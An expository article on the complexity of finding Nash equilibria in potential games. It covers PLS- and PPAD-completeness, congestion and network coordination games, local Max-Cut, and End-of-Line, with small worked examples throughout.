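# The complexity of finding Nash equilibria in potential games: PPAD, PLS and their intersection

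## Potential games, Nash equilibria and problems that always have a solution

A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever any player alone switches strategy. Examples include drivers choosing routes through a congested road network and teammates who all receive the same reward. Every potential game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone.

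Even when an equilibrium is known to exist, it may be hard to compute. How hard depends on whether the players may randomise. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) summarises both cases. Finding an equilibrium without randomisation is complete for a class of problems called PLS, which means roughly that it is as hard as anything in that class. Finding an approximate equilibrium that may involve randomisation is complete for the problems that PLS shares with a second class, PPAD. For some natural families of games, the randomised case stayed open until September 2026, when *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) settled it for traffic routing on networks and for games played between neighbours on a graph.

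### Games and equilibria

A finite game has n players. Player i has a finite set of actions A_i, and for every profile of actions a = (a_1, …, a_n), one action per player, there is a payoff u_i(a) to each player i. This is essentially the set-up in John Nash's two-page note of 1950, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. A player who commits to one action plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions, and since the players draw their actions independently, player i's expected payoff under mixed strategies x_1, …, x_n is

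u_i(x) = Σ_a u_i(a) · x_1(a_1) · … · x_n(a_n).

A profile x is a Nash equilibrium if no player i can raise u_i by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. It is enough to check deviations to single actions, because the expected payoff of a mixed deviation is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions and can't exceed the largest of them. For the same reason, any two actions that a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must have the same expected payoff, and this condition is the standard way to find mixed equilibria by hand. A pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, is a special case of a mixed one. Many of the complexity results concern ε-equilibria, a slightly weaker notion in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

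Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but some have none in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so at every pure profile the loser wants to switch.

A Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single player, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if two players could both do better by changing their strategies together. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) distinguished his theory from the earlier theory of coalitions by assuming that each participant acts independently.

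### Potentials

A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ on pure profiles such that, for every player i, every profile a and every alternative action a_i′,

Φ(a_i′, a_−i) − Φ(a) = u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a),

where a_−i stands for the actions of everyone except i. The simplest case is an identical-interest game, in which all players receive the same payoff; that payoff is then the potential.

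A finite potential game always has a pure equilibrium. Because there are finitely many profiles, some profile a maximises the potential Φ. If player i deviates from a, the player's gain equals the change in Φ, which is at most zero.

When players minimize costs instead of maximizing payoffs, a minimum of Φ is a pure equilibrium. The argument only requires comparing a with profiles that differ from it in one player's action, so any local maximum, meaning a profile where no single player's switch raises Φ, is also a pure equilibrium. Conversely, every pure equilibrium is a local maximum, so finding a pure equilibrium is the same task as finding a local optimum of the potential.

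Congestion games are the classic example that does not start from a shared payoff. There is a set of resources, such as the links of a road network. Each player i chooses a set of resources S_i from those available to that player, and resource r has a delay d_r(k) when k players use it. If n_r(S) is the number of players on r in profile S, player i pays the sum of d_r(n_r(S)) over the resources in S_i. The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that these games have the potential

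Φ(S) = Σ_r Σ_{k=1..n_r(S)} d_r(k).

We can read Φ as the total delay when players arrive at each resource one at a time and each incurs the delay at the moment of arrival. Because Φ depends only on how many players use each resource, we can treat a player who switches as the last to have arrived everywhere. Leaving a resource r removes the term d_r(n_r), joining a new one adds d_r(n_r + 1), and resources in both the old and the new set contribute no change. The change in Φ is therefore exactly the change in the player's own cost.

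*Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) gives an example of a small network in which two drivers travel between the same two points and can choose from three routes. The middle route uses a link with delay 2x, a link with no delay and a link with delay 3x, where x is the number of drivers on the link. One outer route shares the 3x link and adds a link with constant delay 5. The other shares the 2x link and adds a link with constant delay 7.

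Suppose the drivers begin on different outer routes, with costs of 8 and 9 and Φ equal to 17. The driver whose cost is 8 can reduce it to 7 by switching to the middle route, which lowers Φ to 16. That switch adds traffic to the 2x link and raises the other driver's cost to 11. The other driver can reduce this to 10 by also taking the middle route, which lowers Φ to 15. Neither driver then has a reason to switch, since leaving the middle route would raise their cost to 11. Each driver's cost is now 10, more than either's at the start. Their total cost has risen from 17 to 20 while the potential has fallen from 17 to 15, so the potential does not measure how well the players do collectively.

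### A game with three equilibria

A small identical-interest game makes the rest of the theory easier to follow. Two players each choose A or B, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 2 | 0 |
| **First player: B** | 0 | 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are pure equilibria, because a player who deviates alone from either one sees their payoff drop to 0. At the two remaining profiles, either player gains by switching. (B, B) is an equilibrium even though the payoff at (A, A) is twice as high, because moving from (B, B) to (A, A) requires both players to switch.

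There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose A. The first player earns 2q from A and 1 − q from B, so is indifferent only when q = 1/3. By symmetry, p = 1/3. The common expected payoff is then 2 · (1/9) + 1 · (4/9) = 2/3, which is worse than in either pure equilibrium. There are no other equilibria. If one player randomises, the other must play A with probability 1/3 and so also randomises. If one player plays a pure strategy, the other's best reply is to match it.

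The potential extends to mixed strategies as the expected common payoff:

Φ(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 3pq − p − q + 1.

Near the mixed equilibrium, we can write p = 1/3 + s and q = 1/3 + t. The linear terms then cancel, leaving Φ = 2/3 + 3st. If only one player moves, s or t is zero and Φ doesn't change, so neither player can gain alone. Φ rises if both shift towards A or both towards B, and falls if they shift in opposite directions, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential.

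The mixed equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of Φ, even though it is not a local optimum. Optimisers call such a point a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), meaning that no allowed direction improves the function to first order. In the example, the slope of Φ is 3q − 1 in the direction of p and 3p − 1 in the direction of q. Both slopes are 0 at the mixed equilibrium, which is a saddle point. (A, A) and (B, B) are also KKT points. At (A, A) both slopes equal 2, but p and q are already at their upper limit of 1. At (B, B) both equal −1, but p and q are already at their lower limit of 0. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan give a short proof that the Nash equilibria are exactly the KKT points of the potential for games on graphs in which every player has two actions and every edge carries a common payoff. The two-player game here is the case of a single edge.

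In this game, a search for a pure equilibrium thus has two acceptable answers, and a search that also allows mixed equilibria has three. The extra answer does not help when there are only four cells to check, but in large games such extra answers are the only reason the two searches can differ in difficulty.

### Why the description of the game matters

A pure equilibrium of an identical-interest game is easy to find when the input is a full table of the common payoff for every profile. The profile with the largest payoff maximises the potential, so it is a pure equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it by reading through the table. This takes time proportional to the length of the table, and complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the input. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "efficient", if on inputs of length n it takes at most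 c·n^k steps for some constants c and k.) Kesselheim (2020), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, points out that pure equilibria of any game in table form are also easy to find, because the input is about as long as the list of profiles and an algorithm can check them all. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a general game, however, is PPAD-complete even with two players and explicit payoff matrices.

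Nobody writes out a game with many players as a payoff table, because the table would be too long. Roth (2025), in *Congestion Games*, counts k^n numbers for a single player's payoffs in a game with n players and k actions each. With 50 players and two actions each, that is 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion entries, and a computer reading a billion entries a second would need 13 days to read them. With 100 players, it would need around forty trillion years.

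People instead write down a succinct representation, a description much shorter than the table. A network coordination game puts the players on the nodes of a graph and a small common-payoff game on each edge. Each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs on that player's edges. Even if all 50 players are linked to one another, there are only 1,225 edges with four numbers each, so 4,900 numbers replace the quadrillion. In a congestion game with n players and m resources, nm numbers describe the delays, while the number of profiles can reach 2^(nm). A circuit, which is a small program built from elementary operations that computes the payoff from the profile, is a still more general description.

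In a network congestion game, the input is a network with a start and destination for each player, whose strategies are all the paths between the two. A player can have too many paths to list, so a mixed equilibrium, like the input, needs a compact representation. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan require a list of polynomially many paths for each player, with a rational probability for each path.

When the input is a short description of the game, the table is exponentially longer than the input, so reading off its largest entry is no longer efficient. Some succinct games are still easy. Roughgarden describes one with n players and 2^n profiles in which player i chooses between a free resource open to everyone and a private resource that costs i. Everybody takes the free one, so no search is needed. Hardness is a claim about the worst games that a type of description can express, and it has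 to be proved.

### Search problems and reductions

Every potential game has an equilibrium, so the yes-or-no questions that textbook complexity theory mostly studies don't capture the difficulty of finding one. *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs* (Papadimitriou, 1994) defines a search problem by a relation R between inputs x and solutions y, where y is at most polynomially longer than x and a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether R(x, y) holds. The task is to return some y with R(x, y), or to report that none exists. FNP, the search version of NP, is the class of these problems, and FP is the class of those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. TFNP lies between the two and consists of the total search problems, where every input has at least one solution.

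Equilibrium problems in potential games fit this pattern. The potential guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and checking one is easy. If the description of a congestion game lists each player's strategies, one can try each player's alternatives in turn. If the strategies are paths too numerous to list, a shortest-path computation replaces this search. When delays are proportional to the number of users, a player's expected delay on each link depends only on how likely each of the other players is to use it, so the best deviation is the shortest path under those expected delays.

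A reduction compares the difficulty of two search problems. A reduction from problem X to problem Y consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. The instance map turns an input of X into an input of Y, and the decoder turns any solution of the new input back into a solution of the original one. The decoder must handle every solution because an algorithm for Y may return any of them. Given an efficient algorithm for Y, we can solve X efficiently by translating the input, solving the resulting instance of Y, and decoding the solution, so Y is at least as hard as X.

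Let X be the search for a possibly mixed equilibrium in some family of potential games and Y the search for a pure one. X reduces to Y because a pure equilibrium is also a valid mixed one, so the instance map can leave the game unchanged and the decoder can return the pure equilibrium as it is. Finding a mixed equilibrium is therefore no harder than finding a pure one. These maps don't reduce Y to X, because a solver for X might return a mixed equilibrium, such as the saddle at (1/3, 1/3), and the decoder would have to produce a pure equilibrium from it. That is trivial in the two-player game, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general for large succinct games.

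Classes such as PLS and PPAD each have a defining problem. A problem is in the class if it reduces to the defining problem, hard for the class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if both hold. Membership gives an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and hardness gives a lower bound. A problem in the class can therefore still be trivial, as the game with the free resource would be if posed as its own search problem. Because reductions compose, a new problem can be proved hard by reducing a single known hard problem for the class to it.

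### Why NP-hardness is the wrong yardstick

NP-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem is intractable, and some equilibrium problems are NP-hard. Gilboa and Zemel showed this for the problem of finding an equilibrium of a two-player game in which both players earn at least a given amount. Roughgarden presents a reduction from the clique problem, which is the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, given the graph and the number k.

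In the constructed game, each player picks a vertex and chooses to be "nice" or "mean". Two nice players each earn 1 + ε on the same vertex, where ε = 1/(2k), 1 on adjacent vertices and 0 otherwise. A mean player who picks the same vertex as a nice one takes k from that player, and all other combinations pay 0. If the graph has a clique of size k, both players can be nice and pick one of its vertices uniformly at random, and each then earns 1 + ε/k on average. The threat of a mean opponent keeps a nice player from concentrating on a few vertices, so every equilibrium that pays at least 1 + ε/k comes from such a clique.

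The hardness here comes entirely from the payoff requirement. Without it, a solver may answer with the equilibrium in which both players are mean and choose vertices uniformly at random. Both earn 0, and a player who switched to being nice would lose. This equilibrium exists for every graph, so finding it gives no information about cliques.

The obstacle applies to every problem in TFNP. Suppose the clique problem reduced to finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game. The decoder would need the option of answering "no clique", since every congestion game has a solution and not every graph has a clique of size k. Take a graph without one. The instance map turns it into a congestion game, which has a pure equilibrium S by Rosenthal's argument, and the decoder must answer "no clique" when given S. Anyone who receives S can rerun the instance map, check that S is an equilibrium, and rerun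 the decoder to get the same answer, all in polynomial time, so S is a short, checkable proof that the graph has no clique of size k.

NP contains the problems that have short proofs when the answer is yes, and coNP contains those that have short proofs when the answer is no. The clique problem is NP-complete, so short proofs of "no clique" would give every problem in NP short proofs for its negative answers, and NP would equal coNP. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists believe it about as firmly. Papadimitriou states the general result that an FNP-complete problem in TFNP would imply NP = coNP. This is not evidence that equilibria are easy to find. If every problem in TFNP had an efficient algorithm, then P would equal NP ∩ coNP and factoring large integers would be easy, which few people expect.

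Papadimitriou argues that TFNP probably has no complete problems, which would rule out equilibrium search as one. His reason is that a relation R is total only if every input has a solution, and no algorithm can decide from a description of R whether this holds. He instead classified total problems by the argument that proves their solutions exist. PLS contains problems whose solutions exist because repeated improvement must stop, and PPAD contains those whose solutions exist because a directed path that has a start must have an end.

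## PLS: finding a pure equilibrium by local improvement

If the players of a finite potential game keep making profitable switches, one player at a time, the potential rises with each switch, so they eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. Programmers use the same procedure, called local search, on hard optimisation problems. They start from some solution and keep replacing it with a slightly different, better one. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, observed that popular versions of local search had stopped within a reasonable time in every reported study. But for many of them, nobody knew a method guaranteed to find a stopping point in polynomial time. The paper defined the class PLS, short for polynomial local search, to find out how hard that task is.

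### Three algorithms

Every input of a PLS problem comes with a finite set of candidate solutions. Each candidate has an integer value and a set of neighbours, and it is a local optimum if no neighbour has a better value. Johnson and colleagues require three polynomial-time algorithms:

- Algorithm A returns a starting candidate.
- Algorithm B computes the value of a candidate.
- Algorithm C takes a candidate and returns a better neighbour, or reports that there is none.

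The task is to find any local optimum. Running A once and then C repeatedly must end at one, because the value improves every time. The definition bounds the time for each step but not the number of steps. The whole run takes polynomial time if the values are limited to polynomially many integers, but it may take longer if they can be exponentially large.

The search for a pure equilibrium fits this definition whenever the potential is easy to compute. The candidates are the pure profiles, two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's action, and the value is the potential. Algorithm A can return any profile. Algorithm C looks for a player with a profitable switch, as in checking an equilibrium. So the problem is in PLS, and the remaining question is whether it is as hard as every other problem in the class.

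### Iter

Iter is a version of local search that keeps only the argument that improvement must stop. The points 1, 2, …, 2^n lie on a line, and a circuit C sends each point v to a point C(v), with C(1) > 1. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) defines a solution as either a point that C moves to the left or a point that C moves to the right onto a fixed point (a point that C maps to itself).

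A solution always exists. If we start at point 1 and apply C repeatedly, we must reach a point w that C does not move to the right, because the line is finite. If C moves w to the left, w is a solution. If C leaves w where it is, the point we visited just before w is a solution.

If C never moves anything left, the last point, 2^n, is always a stop, so finding a stop would be trivial. The problem therefore asks for the point before a stop. In an eight-point example from Fearnley and colleagues, C fixes the points 2, 6 and 8, and the solutions are 3 and 7. No other point leads to 2, so that stop gives no solution.

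Any local search for a maximum translates into Iter. We give each candidate a number whose leading digits are its value and whose remaining digits describe the candidate. The circuit sends point 1 to the number of the starting candidate. If a candidate isn't a local optimum, the circuit sends its number to the number of the better neighbour found by algorithm C. It maps every other number to itself. Every improvement is then a move to the right, and a solution of Iter is a point that the circuit sends to a local optimum.

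The translation also works in reverse. The candidates are the points that C moves right, and the value of v is v itself. The only neighbour of v is C(v), provided C moves C(v) right as well. At a local optimum v, C therefore either fixes C(v) or moves it left. If C fixes C(v), then v solves Iter, and if C moves C(v) left, then C(v) solves Iter. Iter is therefore PLS-complete, a result that Fearnley and colleagues credit to Morioka (2001).

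### From circuits to cuts

Johnson and colleagues started from a different complete problem, Flip. The input is a circuit whose output we read as a binary number, and the task is to find an input string whose output can't be improved by flipping a single bit. Proving completeness is difficult because one improving step in an arbitrary PLS problem may change many bits at once. Their construction keeps two copies of the current solution and two extra bits that record the stage of the process. It writes the better solution into one copy bit by bit, then transfers it to the other. If solutions have p bits, the construction multiplies every cost by 2p + 4, which leaves enough room between consecutive costs for each small step to count as an improvement.

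Circuits can compute anything, so it is not very surprising that they can encode any local search. Yannakakis and Schaffer showed in 1991 that much simpler problems, including local Max-Cut, are also PLS-complete. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two sides, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between them. Finding the heaviest cut is NP-hard, but local Max-Cut only requires a cut whose weight can't be increased by moving a single vertex to the other side. Kesselheim gives an example with four vertices and edges of weight 1 to 6. One cut has weight 15, and moving any vertex lowers the weight to 12 or less. That cut is a correct answer even though another cut has weight 17.

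Local Max-Cut can be viewed as a game in which each vertex is a player with the actions Left and Right, and every player's payoff is the weight of the resulting cut. This is an identical-interest game, so the weight of the cut is its potential. A deviation by one player moves one vertex to the other side, so the pure equilibria are exactly the local optima. The reduction's instance map only has to reinterpret the graph as this game, and the decoder returns the set of players who chose Left.

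In a triangle with vertices a, b and c and edge weights ab = 3, bc = 2 and ac = 1, the eight profiles give only four distinct cuts, because swapping the two sides doesn't change the cut.

| Division of the players | Edges cut | Payoff to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All on one side | none | 0 |
| c alone | ac, bc | 3 |
| a alone | ab, ac | 4 |
| b alone | ab, bc | 5 |

Suppose everybody starts on the left. If a moves to the right, the payoff rises from 0 to 4. If c then joins a, the edge ac is no longer cut but bc is, and the payoff rises to 5. Nobody can now improve the payoff by moving alone, since it would fall to 3 if a moved, to 0 if b moved and to 4 if c moved.

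The order of moves matters. If b moves first, the payoff reaches 5 in one step. If c moves first, then b, the payoff goes from 0 to 3 to 4, and c must move back to the left to bring it to 5. So a vertex can reverse an earlier move even though every move is an improvement, and in larger graphs this can happen a great many times.

Since local Max-Cut is PLS-complete, so is finding a pure equilibrium in identical-interest games whose payoffs come from a weighted graph in this way. The reduction works only if the solver returns a pure equilibrium, because the same game also has a mixed equilibrium that can be written down without a search.

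In 2011, Cai and Daskalakis used almost the same construction for network coordination games in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*. The endpoints of an edge each earn its weight if they choose different sides and nothing otherwise, so players now earn only from their own edges. With b alone in the triangle, a earns 3, b earns 5 and c earns 2. Half the sum of the payoffs is again 5, the weight of the cut. Cai and Daskalakis prove that half the total payoff is a potential for every network coordination game. Finding a pure equilibrium of these games is therefore PLS-complete, even though each edge is a two-player game that can be solved by inspection.

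Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, proved that local Max-Cut remains PLS-complete when no vertex has more than five edges, so the coordination games are hard even if no player has more than five neighbours. When every vertex has three edges, local search stops after O(n²) steps, where n is the number of vertices.

### Congestion games

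The cut problem also reduces to finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game. In Kesselheim's version of the reduction, each edge of the graph becomes a left and a right resource. Each resource costs a single user nothing, and costs two users the weight of the edge each. A player takes either the left resources of all their edges or the right ones, so their cost is the total weight of their edges to neighbours on the same side. Rosenthal's potential is then the total weight of the uncut edges. In the triangle's equilibrium, a and c share a side and have cost 1 each, b has cost 0, and the potential is 6 − 5 = 1.

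In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) were the first to prove that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. They also showed that requiring all players to have the same strategies does not by itself make the problem easier, and neither does requiring the strategies to be paths through a network.

For identical strategies, they start from a game in which players have different strategy sets. They give each player i a new resource e_i and add it to every strategy in that player's set. Each new resource has no delay with one user and an extremely large delay with two or more. Every player may then choose a strategy from any of the sets. In equilibrium no two players use the same new resource, so exactly one player chooses from each of the original sets, and removing the new resources leaves an equilibrium of the original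 game.

The proof for networks in which players have different starts and destinations is much longer. A player in a network can combine pieces of intended paths into a route that corresponds to nothing in the original problem, and the construction has to make all such routes unattractive. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) gives a simpler proof that also covers networks with two-way links. It first reduces Max-Cut to games in which each player has only two options, a single resource or a fixed set of several, and then builds those games into networks.

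The two restrictions together do make the problem easy. When all players travel through a network from one start to one destination, and delays never fall as more players join a link, Fabrikant and colleagues find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time. They use minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending a given number of units through a network as cheaply as possible when each link has a capacity and a price per unit. Standard algorithms solve this problem efficiently and return a flow in whole units if the capacities are whole numbers.

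With n players, the method replaces each link with n parallel copies that can carry one unit each and have costs d(1), d(2), …, d(n), where d(k) is the link's delay with k users. A minimum-cost flow uses the lower-cost copies first, so k units on a link cost d(1) + … + d(k), which is that link's term in Rosenthal's potential. A minimum-cost flow of n units therefore minimises the potential, and splitting it into n paths gives each player a route.

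Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate congestion games with an example in which three players travel from S to T through a network with two intermediate points, X and Y. The delays are as follows.

| Link | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The minimum-cost flow sends two units through X and one through Y, for a total cost of (2 + 3) + (2 + 3) + 4 + 1 = 15. Each player who goes through X has a delay of 6 and would have at least 9 on any other route. The player who goes through Y has a delay of 5 and would have at least 7 on any other route.

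Local search finds the same equilibrium here. If the players start on three different routes, the potential is 18. The player going through only Y can cut their delay from 9 to 8 by going through only X, lowering the potential to 17. The player who visits both X and Y then has a delay of 7 and can cut it to 5 by going through only Y, lowering the potential to 15. The flow algorithm skips these intermediate profiles, which makes little difference with three players but a very large one in some bigger networks.

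The method fails when players have different destinations, because a flow algorithm that treats all units alike may send them to the wrong destinations. Distinguishing the units gives a multicommodity flow problem, for which finding a minimum-cost integer flow is NP-hard in general.

The same division between easy and hard cases holds for perfect equilibria, a stricter kind of equilibrium that still makes sense if players occasionally choose an action by mistake. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete for succinctly described potential games but takes polynomial time in symmetric network congestion games.

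Fabrikant and colleagues also considered a looser definition of a potential, in which the function only has to rise, by any amount, whenever a deviating player gains. They showed that for every problem in PLS there is a family of games with such potentials whose pure equilibria are exactly the problem's local optima.

### Long paths and hard destinations

PLS-completeness means that no method of finding a pure equilibrium runs in polynomial time unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm, a possibility nobody has ruled out.

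Fabrikant and colleagues also proved, without any complexity assumption, that some congestion games have profiles from which every path of profitable switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long. From those profiles, no rule for choosing who moves next can avoid a long path. Such games exist in all three of their PLS-complete cases: general congestion games, those in which all players have the same strategies, and those on networks where players have different endpoints.

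Paths can be long only when the weights are large. In the Max-Cut game with whole-number weights, every move adds at least 1 to the cut, so a path can't have more steps than the total weight of the edges. If all weights are 1, as Kesselheim points out, local search stops after at most as many steps as there are edges. But a weight of 2^100 takes only about a hundred binary digits to write, so even a short input can have a bound too large to be useful.

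A game can have exponentially long improvement paths and still be easy to solve. Ackermann and colleagues showed that some symmetric network congestion games have starting profiles from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long, yet minimum-cost flow solves these games in polynomial time. The same is true of linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. The simplex method is a local search that moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, and most rules for choosing the next corner take exponentially many steps on some inputs. Johnson and colleagues pointed to the ellipsoid method, which reaches the optimum in polynomial time without moving from corner to corner.

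In some congestion games, every sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium quickly. Ackermann and colleagues proved this for games in which each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, such as single resources or the spanning trees of a graph. With n players, m resources and at most q resources in a strategy, the players reach an equilibrium after at most n²·m·q best responses.

The proof removes the large numbers by replacing each delay with its rank in the sorted list of all delays. The game has at most nm different delays, one for each resource and number of users, so no rank is larger than nm. In a matroid game, a best response that lowers a player's true delay also lowers the player's delay measured in ranks, so Rosenthal's potential, computed from the ranks, falls by at least 1 each time. This potential is a sum of at most nq ranks, so it can fall at most n²·m·q times.

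Finding the particular equilibrium that an improvement path reaches can also be much harder than finding some equilibrium. Johnson and colleagues show this for local search with an example that uses a logical formula with n variables. Each assignment of true and false is read as a number from 0 to 2^n − 1. The search tries to lower a function that is 0 if the assignment satisfies the formula and equals the assignment's number otherwise. It starts from 2^n − 1, and the only neighbour of s is s − 1.

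The search counts down until it reaches a satisfying assignment, or to 0 if there is none. We can easily check assignment 0 beforehand, so assume it doesn't satisfy the formula. The search then ends at 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so predicting where it ends is NP-hard. But finding some local optimum is easy, because 0 is always one.

Finding the particular local optimum where the search ends can be NP-hard, whereas NP-hardness of finding an arbitrary local optimum would imply NP = coNP. One can quickly check that a candidate is a local optimum, but checking that the search would end there may require running the whole search. For congestion games, Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium reachable from a given starting profile by profitable switches is PSPACE-complete in the same three cases. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial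 amount of memory and no limit on time, and it contains NP.

Results about improvement paths don't settle how hard it is to find a local optimum. For local Max-Cut on graphs with at most four edges per vertex, Elsässer and Tscheuschner report that Monien and Tscheuschner had found exponentially long improvement paths and shown that computing a local optimum reachable from a given cut is PSPACE-complete. Whether finding just some local optimum on these graphs is PLS-complete remained open.

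## PPAD: finding a mixed equilibrium in a general game

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so it can't have a potential. Players who keep making profitable switches cycle through its four profiles forever. Nash's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium. Its proof relies on the principle behind Papadimitriou's class PPAD ("polynomial parity argument in a directed graph") rather than on anything improving. The principle is that in a finite graph where every node has at most one edge in and at most one edge out, a path that has a start must also have an end.

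### End-of-Line

Following the path to its end is easy on a small graph but becomes hard when the graph is too large to write down. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines End-of-Line on a graph whose nodes are the 2^n strings of n bits. The input consists of two circuits, S and P, each with n input bits and n output bits. S computes a candidate successor for every node, and P computes a candidate predecessor. An edge runs from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles.

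The circuits must satisfy P(0^n) = 0^n ≠ S(0^n), which makes the all-zero string a known source, meaning a node with no edge in. The task is to find a string x such that either

- P(S(x)) ≠ x, so no edge leaves x, or
- S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0^n, so no edge enters x and x is not the known source.

Here is an instance with n = 3, with the eight strings written as the numbers 0 to 7.

| Node x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
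|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x) | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| P(x) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The first path starts at the known source, node 0, goes through 5 and 2, and ends at 7. A second path runs from 4 to 1, and nodes 3 and 6 form a cycle. The solutions are 7, 1 and 4, since either end of a path is a solution unless it is node 0. Each path has two ends, so the number of ends other than node 0 is odd.

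Applying S repeatedly from 0^n always leads to a solution. The path can't return to a node it has visited, because 0^n has no incoming edge and no other node has more than one. But the path may run through all 2^n nodes. The node numbers don't measure progress along it either, since here they go 0, 5, 2, 7, whereas in Iter every step increases the number. The distance from the source does grow with each step, but nobody knows how to compute it quickly from a node's number.

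Asking for the end of one particular path makes the problem much harder. Finding the node where the path from 0^n ends is PSPACE-complete (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). Any computation that uses polynomial memory has an equivalent version in which every step is reversible. If the nodes are the possible states of the computer, and S computes the next state and P the previous one, then the path from the initial state ends at the result of the computation, while the end of a different path gives no information about that result.

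A problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End-of-Line.

### From equilibria to paths

Nash's proof turns equilibria into fixed points of a function. Take a mixed profile and let g_j be the amount by which action j would raise a player's expected payoff, or 0 if it wouldn't. Nash's function replaces the probability x_j of action j by

(x_j + g_j) / (1 + Σ_k g_k),

and does the same for every action of every player. If both players in matching pennies show heads for certain, and the stake is 1, the loser would gain 2 by showing tails. The function moves the loser's probability of tails from 0 to 2/3 and leaves the winner alone.

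At an equilibrium every g_j is 0, so the function leaves the players' strategies unchanged. Conversely, suppose they are unchanged. Each player gives positive probability to at least one action that does no better than the player's average. That action's g_j is 0, so the function divides its probability by 1 + Σ_k g_k. The probability stays the same only if every g_k is 0, which means the player has no profitable deviation.

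The function is continuous, and by Brouwer's theorem a continuous function from a region such as a triangle or a cube to itself has a fixed point. A standard proof uses Sperner's lemma, which concerns a triangle divided into small triangles, with every vertex coloured 0, 1 or 2. If the large triangle's three corners have different colours, and each vertex on a side has the colour of one of that side's two corners, then some small triangle has all three colours.

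The proof walks from one small triangle to the next through doors, which are edges with one end coloured 0 and the other coloured 1. The outer boundary has an odd number of doors, all on the side between corners 0 and 1, and Goldberg adds a few triangles outside that side so that only one remains. The walk enters through that door. If the third vertex of the triangle it enters has colour 2, the walk ends. Otherwise the third vertex has colour 0 or 1, and the walk leaves through the triangle's only other door. The walk can't revisit a triangle or get back outside, so it must end at a triangle with three colours. Since the walk always crosses doors with colour 0 on the same side, it has a direction, and this is an instance of End-of-Line with triangles as nodes.

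To find a fixed point of a function f, we give each point x the colour of a corner that f does not move it closer to. If a very small triangle has all three colours, f moves nearby points away from every corner. A continuous function can do this only if it barely moves them. Binary search would quickly find a change of colour in one dimension, but it fails in two because neither half of the region is guaranteed to contain a solution.

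For games, Daskalakis and colleagues use a similar subdivision of the space of mixed profiles. It has exponentially many pieces, but the number of bits needed to name one is only polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε). Finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore in PPAD even when ε is exponentially small.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium by following a path specific to two-player games. In Goldberg's description, we first give one player a bonus for one action, large enough that the player always takes that action. The game then has an obvious equilibrium. We vary the bonus and follow the equilibrium as it changes, until the bonus is 0.

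The common-payoff game from earlier, with payoffs of 2 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B), illustrates these paths. Let the first player receive a bonus b for choosing B. When b is above 2, the only equilibrium is (B, B). It remains an equilibrium as b falls to 0, where the algorithm stops. The other two equilibria are the ends of a second path. This path starts at (A, A) with no bonus, and b rises to 2, where the first player becomes indifferent. That player's probability of A then falls from 1 to 1/3 while b stays at 2. At 1/3 the second player becomes indifferent too. As b returns to 0, the second player's probability of A falls from 1 to 1/3, and the path ends at the mixed equilibrium.

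The two ends of a path differ in a sign called the index, which here is positive for the two pure equilibria and negative for the mixed one. Either kind of end is a valid solution to End-of-Line. Accepting only sinks, the nodes where a path stops, defines an apparently larger class called PPADS. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for this class when the index must be positive.

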